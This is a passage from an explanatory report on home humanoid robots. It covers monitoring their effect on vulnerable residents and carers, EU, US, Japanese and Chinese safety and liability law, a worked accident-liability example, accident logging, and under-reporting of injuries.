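**People with dementia** may forget that the robot is there and be frightened by it every morning. They may not be able to explain what is wrong, so a carer has to watch for signs such as pacing, shouting or refusing to enter a room. The Japanese trial excluded people with cognitive impairments, so its results don't apply to them.

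People living alone could gain the most from a robot that calls for help, but nobody else is there to notice missed tablets, poor sleep or a growing fear of the machine. A relative or neighbour should ask about these things regularly, and not only through the robot.

Paid carers usually have no say in buying the robot, but they may have to work in front of its cameras, step around it while carrying a full basin and deal with its faults. A 30 kg robot lying on the floor is too heavy for one person to lift safely.

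Evidence about carers' workload comes mainly from care homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may disable a system if its alerts add to their work, and they recommend measuring false alarms per day and the time it takes to recover from faults. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports success rates that amount to about 17 failures in 119 runs for a delivery robot tested in an elderly-care facility and an office building. A carer who visits five homes may find a different robot in each, and needs to know how to stop and switch off every one.

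### What to watch in the first three months

The household should start its notes a week before the robot arrives, to have a baseline. After that, weekly checks in the first month and monthly checks in the second and third should be enough. The thresholds below are suggestions, as no trial has tested them.

| What to watch | Signs that call for closer supervision | Signs that call for stopping or removing the robot |
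|---|---|---|
| Trips and frights | A near-fall, or the same person startled twice in a week | A fall involving the robot, or fear that doesn't fade |
| Sleep | The robot wakes someone twice in a week | Someone can't sleep because the robot is in the home |
| Movement | Steps down by a fifth | Standing up or climbing stairs becomes harder |
| Medicine and food | A late or missed dose | The wrong medicine or an allergen reaches a person |
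| Hygiene | Somebody forgets to clean the hand after a bathroom job | Two people fall ill after eating food that the robot handled |
| Mood | Someone avoids a room or stops inviting friends | Lasting distress, or repeated fright in a person with dementia |
| Company | Fewer visits or calls than before | The person withdraws from people and prefers the robot |
| Carers' work | The robot takes more time than it saves | A carer is hurt or feels unsafe |

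Adults can also fill in the WHO-5, the five-question well-being scale that Murayama and Takase used. It takes about a minute. A score below 13 out of 25 is a common reason to see a doctor about possible depression, whether or not the robot is the cause. Harder breathing, weaker legs or a stomach illness also need a doctor's attention, and changing the robot's settings is not enough.

If it isn't clear whether the robot is causing poor sleep, the household can switch it off and put it out of sight for a week. Better sleep during that week suggests that the robot is the cause, and worse sleep after it returns makes this more likely. Before the test begins, somebody must take over any medicine or meals the robot handles. If a child or a person with dementia has become attached to the robot, the family should explain where it is going and arrange visits, games or walks for the time they used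 to spend with it.

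## Legal duties and responsibility for accidents

Neither the European Union (EU) nor the United States has a law specifically for humanoids in private homes. General laws on machines, software and defective products apply instead. Some govern what a manufacturer must do before selling a robot, and others determine who pays after an accident.

### European laws and their dates

| From | Law | What it means for a home robot |
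|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturers must report accidents that kill or seriously harm someone |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers must report attacks on their products |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | People injured by products first supplied after this date can claim for faulty software |
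| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New safety requirements cover machines that learn |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Products must be secure and receive security updates |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for products | Human oversight becomes a duty for high-risk AI |

A robot that reaches the market before one of these dates often stays under the older rules, so buyers should ask when the company first supplied their particular robot, as well as when it launched the model.

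### Machinery or household appliance?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. The corrected official text gives its start date as 20 January 2027, although the law firm Osborne Clarke gives 14 January. The Regulation covers assemblies of linked parts that have at least one moving part and are driven by something other than human or animal effort. A robot with motorised arms fits this description, even if the manufacturer has not yet installed the software for its chores.

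However, Article 2 excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so it is excluded if it is also a household appliance. The Regulation doesn't define "household appliance".

There is a good case that a humanoid that folds laundry and loads the dishwasher is a household appliance. The European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking. The 2006 directive excluded only appliances under the low-voltage rules, which start at 75 volts for direct current, so many battery-powered machines still counted as machinery. The exclusion now also covers appliances under the radio rules, which have no minimum voltage.

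The EU's machinery rules seem to cover at least some home robots. Unlike an ordinary appliance, a humanoid opens doors, carries heavy loads and may help a person out of a chair. The Commission listed the European edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, under the old machinery rules, which would make little sense if those rules excluded every home robot. Some manufacturers also treat their robots as machinery. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that AiMOGA, part of the Chinese carmaker Chery, obtained certificates for its Mornine humanoid under both the machinery and the radio rules.

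Robotic lawnmowers are a weaker comparison because the Commission's guide doesn't count garden machines as household appliances. EGMF's *Robotic Mowers* lists both the 2006 machinery directive and the radio rules for these mowers. The consumer organisation ANEC includes the 2006 directive among the laws that can cover household appliances, so home use alone has never excluded a machine from the directive.

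The better reading is that a general-purpose robot strong enough to injure someone is machinery, but a court or the Commission could decide otherwise. Much depends on the answer:

| Question | If the robot is machinery | If it is a household appliance with Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|
| Which safety rules apply before sale? | The Machinery Regulation | The radio rules, which include general safety goals |
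| Are there specific rules on learning and remote supervision? | Yes | No |
| Does an outside body check its safety? | Only if a self-evolving system performs a safety function | Usually not |
| Would the AI Act's oversight duty reach it? | Through new machinery rules by August 2028, if its AI is high-risk | Directly from August 2028, but probably only in rare cases |
| Do the cybersecurity and liability laws apply? | Yes | Yes |

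The EU declaration of conformity lists the laws that the robot meets, so a buyer can use it to find out which route the manufacturer chose. If the declaration doesn't mention machinery, the buyer has reason to ask how the manufacturer assessed the risk of falls and collisions.

### Rules for robots that learn

Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, describes robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" as new elements of the Machinery Regulation. Its safety requirements include the following:

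- The risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the robot is meant to evolve.
- Neither the robot nor its user may change a safety setting in a way that could create danger, even while the robot is learning.
- The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- Where relevant, it must communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way its operators understand.
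- It must detect people, pets and obstacles that could be at risk, unless it works in an enclosed zone.
- Nothing it holds may fall.

A "defined task" is hard to specify for a general-purpose robot, since "helping in the kitchen" could include almost anything. The manufacturer should list the loads, rooms and activities it has assessed and have the software block any others.

The Regulation also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over. Taken literally, this would rule out most two-legged robots. But if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer need only come as close to it as possible. A maker of two-legged robots would have to show why it could not come closer, for example by using a wheeled base.

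Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves. An independent body must examine any system that has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning and performs a safety function, such as detecting a child and triggering a protective stop. It is unclear whether a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale still counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, manufacturers could certify their own child detectors that use such networks. The CE mark signals that a product meets EU rules, and an independent body's number beside it indicates that an outside check took place.

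For mobile machines that work autonomously, the Regulation requires a "supervisory function" where relevant. It lets a person receive alerts remotely and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, if they can see the working area directly or by camera. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a home robot whenever nobody could receive its alerts, but it is arguable whether home robots need the function, because the Regulation requires it only "where relevant".

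A remote operator who moves the robot's arms does more than the Regulation allows a supervisor to do. The Regulation counts a person who guides a machine's travel by remote control as a "driver". A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. Manufacturers must also avoid designs whose monitoring requires long concentration, so they would struggle to justify one that relies on a parent watching the robot all evening.

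### When human oversight becomes a duty

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the law so that Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

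The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party check. Software that only adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A network that decides how to fold towels might therefore be a safety component if it also controls an arm strong enough to hurt someone. But the AI is still not high-risk if the manufacturer may certify the robot without a third party.

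Article 14 can apply directly to a robot that is a household appliance with Wi-Fi, because radio equipment stayed in the other part of the AI Act's list. But a third-party check that concerns only radio interference no longer makes a product high-risk, so Article 14 probably would not apply to most of these robots. The same humanoid could therefore face stricter oversight rules if it is classed as a machine than if it is classed as an appliance.

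The family does not bear the duty in either case, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The exemption does not cover a company that employs remote operators.

### Security and compensation

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software and a data connection. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in a product. From December 2027 they must also fix weaknesses for as long as people can expect to use the product, which normally means at least five years. The reporting duties do not cover a robot that falls on someone because of a worn knee joint.

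The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product, and an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

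A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), would have required courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment. The final Directive also mentions new features the product acquires after sale, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*. If a later update under the manufacturer's control made a robot dangerous, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The same applies if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety.

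Two rules help claimants who cannot inspect the software. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm.

Osborne Clarke warns that liability could extend to companies that train algorithms or label data. That is plausible if their work forms a component of the robot, but labelling some pictures alone is unlikely to be enough. The firm adds that the new Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not address AI or software. The UK's Law Commission is reviewing product liability.

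### The United States, Japan and China

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household products. It doesn't approve them before sale and has no specific rule for home humanoids. It can make a mandatory rule only if a voluntary standard would not reduce the risk enough or too few companies would follow it.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably points to an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or to a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A company that isn't sure can normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The CPSC can also order companies to answer questions in writing. After a hearing, it can order them to stop selling a product and to repair it,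 replace it or refund buyers, although companies usually agree to a recall without an order. For a robot, the repair might be a software update.

Compensation is mostly a matter for state law. The article on Mondaq explains how three common claims could apply to a home robot:

- Design: the robot is unreasonably dangerous even when it works as planned. If it keeps learning after sale, lawyers may disagree about what its design is.
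- Manufacture: an individual robot has a faulty part. With many suppliers, finding the part may take specialist engineers.
- Warning: the company failed to explain a limitation, such as when the robot may topple or grip too hard.

Design claims are less difficult if the manufacturer freezes the robot's learned behaviour between updates, because experts can then test the exact version that caused the accident. According to the article, a warning claim may be the easiest to bring. But anyone assessing the robot's risks has to assume that a warning in a manual will not protect a visitor who never saw it. In many states, a company must choose a reasonable safer design if one exists, even if it also prints a warning.

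Japan's Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers and importers to report serious accidents to the Consumer Affairs Agency within ten days of learning about them. Serious accidents include deaths, fires and injuries that take at least 30 days to heal, but not a bruise or a brief fright. The agency publishes reports and can spot patterns across households.

China's national committee for humanoid standards released a framework in early 2026 that includes a part on safety and ethics. Such a framework sets out which standards the country intends to have, but does not by itself require a manufacturer to pass a test. In China, standards marked GB are mandatory and those marked GB/T are recommended, so a buyer should check which kind a robot meets.

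### A pan falls on a visitor

Suppose a woman in the EU buys a robot in 2027 and teaches it to carry a 2 kg pan from the stove to the table. One night, the manufacturer updates the robot's software. The next evening, a visitor's chair blocks the robot's way, and the owner lets a remote operator take over. As the operator turns the robot's wrist, the pan slips and burns the visitor's foot.

| Party | What it could be liable for | Records that would help decide |
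|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | An unsafe update, a weak hand, or accepting a task it should have refused | Software versions, tests of the update, grip forces, earlier complaints |
| Maker of a part or AI model | A defective component | The hand itself, sensor checks, the supplier's tests |
| Operator's employer | A careless command, poor training, or too many robots per operator | Commands with times, the video the operator saw, delay, staff rota |
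| Owner | Ignoring a clear warning, or not keeping the visitor away | A recording of the lesson, warnings shown, app settings |
| Importer | The same defects as the manufacturer, if the manufacturer is outside the EU | Invoice, import documents, label |
| Visitor | Nothing to the others, but less compensation if they knocked the arm | Video, force readings, witnesses |

The grip record would probably be the most useful. The pan weighs about 20 N. If the coefficient of friction between the fingers and the handle is 0.4, each side of the hand must press with at least 20 ÷ (2 × 0.4) = 25 N. If the robot pressed with 40 N before the update and 22 N afterwards, the update is the likely cause and the manufacturer is liable. If the software commanded 40 N but the hand applied only 22 N, a motor or sensor was probably faulty.

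If the grip stayed at 40 N until the operator commanded the hand to open, the operator's employer is probably liable for the operator's mistake under national law. The manufacturer may share liability, because a well-designed robot would not have opened its hand above somebody's foot, even on command. The visitor benefits if the manufacturer also employs the operator, because one company is then responsible for both the operator's mistake and the robot's design.

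An owner who teaches her robot to carry a pan isn't automatically responsible for a resulting accident. The manufacturer sold a robot that learns from its owner, so it should have expected her to teach it this task. Also, under the Machinery Regulation, non-professionals who substantially modify their own machine for their own use don't take on a manufacturer's duties. But the owner could be liable for negligence if she dismissed the app's warning that the pan's handle was too smooth.

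If the robot was defective, her mistake doesn't reduce what the visitor can claim from the manufacturer under the Directive. The manufacturer would have to pay in full and could then try to recover a share from her. But a visitor who grabbed the pan as a joke could lose part or all of the compensation.

In the United States, the visitor could claim that a safer design would have kept the robot from handling hot pans, that this particular hand was faulty, or that the company gave no adequate warning. The visitor could also sue the operator's employer and the host for negligence. Mondaq expects the first serious case to resemble the early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, with long disputes over company data and arguments that the user failed to supervise.

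Insurance may not settle the matter quickly. A homeowner's policy might cover the burn but probably not a claim that the robot had recorded the visitor without consent. The manufacturer's policy may not have been written for a product that changes after sale. Before the robot arrives, the owner should ask her insurer in writing whether she is covered for injuries it causes, both when it acts alone and when an operator controls it.

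### Logs as evidence

Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot must be able to keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must also provide for recording the decisions of software-based safety systems and keeping those records for one year. Both kinds of record are meant "exclusively" for proving to a national authority that the machine meets the rules, not for use by injured visitors.

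The one-year safety record may contain nothing about the accident if the pan slipped without any safety system making a decision. The Directive also gives people three years to bring a claim, counted from when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A visitor who waits 18 months may find that the record no longer exists.

A manufacturer could close both gaps with an event recorder like those in cars. The robot would continually overwrite its detailed data, but a fall, a dropped object, a hard contact or an emergency stop would make it save the preceding two minutes. The saved data should include the commands and their source, forces, software version and video. Keeping only these minutes also protects the family's privacy better than storing everything.

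After an accident, and once everyone is safe, the household should:

1. Stop the robot and photograph it, the object and the floor before anyone tidies up.
2. Write down the time, the people present, what they saw and whether an operator was connected.
3. Switch off automatic updates, and avoid a factory reset.
4. Keep the pan and the robot's damaged parts.
5. Ask the manufacturer in writing to preserve all data from the day before until the day after, including the operator's.

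The injured person should send the same request separately, because the owner may also be a defendant and have no interest in preserving the evidence.

### What missing injury reports mean

Most known cases of humanoids hitting or grabbing people happened at shows and events, and the reports don't describe life-threatening injuries. The makers told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths, but that proves little while so few humanoids work in homes.

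Even if 1,000 humanoids had each worked in a home for a year without a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as about three serious injuries per 1,000 robots a year. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 could seriously injure about 30 people a year.

Manufacturers also hear about only some accidents. If five people had suffered serious injuries and each case had a one-in-five chance of reaching the manufacturer, there would be a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that the company had heard of none. A grandparent who falls while making way for the robot may tell the hospital only about the fall. A guest may not know the robot's brand, and a family may blame itself for leaving a door open. Companies have little reason to look for cases that could lead to claims.

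Official statistics could miss such injuries too. Under the Machinery Regulation, EU countries must send the Commission accident data every five years, but only for listed categories of machinery and for unlisted categories that those countries are concerned about. Humanoids have no listed category of their own. Manufacturers have a general duty to report serious accidents, but they can report only those they learn about.

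Road safety offers a model. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The CPSC could use its power to demand written reports in a similar way for home robots. A useful report would include:

- the injury, the person's age, and whether they lived in the home
- what the robot was doing, and whether it acted alone or under an operator's control
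- the robot's model, weight and software version
- whether anyone tried to stop it, and how long that took
- falls and hard contacts that hurt nobody

Companies should also report how many hours their robots worked in homes, because ten injuries would be alarming in 100,000 hours but far less so in 100 million. Families, carers and hospitals need a way to report injuries directly to the regulator, since someone whose parent has just broken a hip may not think of contacting the company that made the robot.
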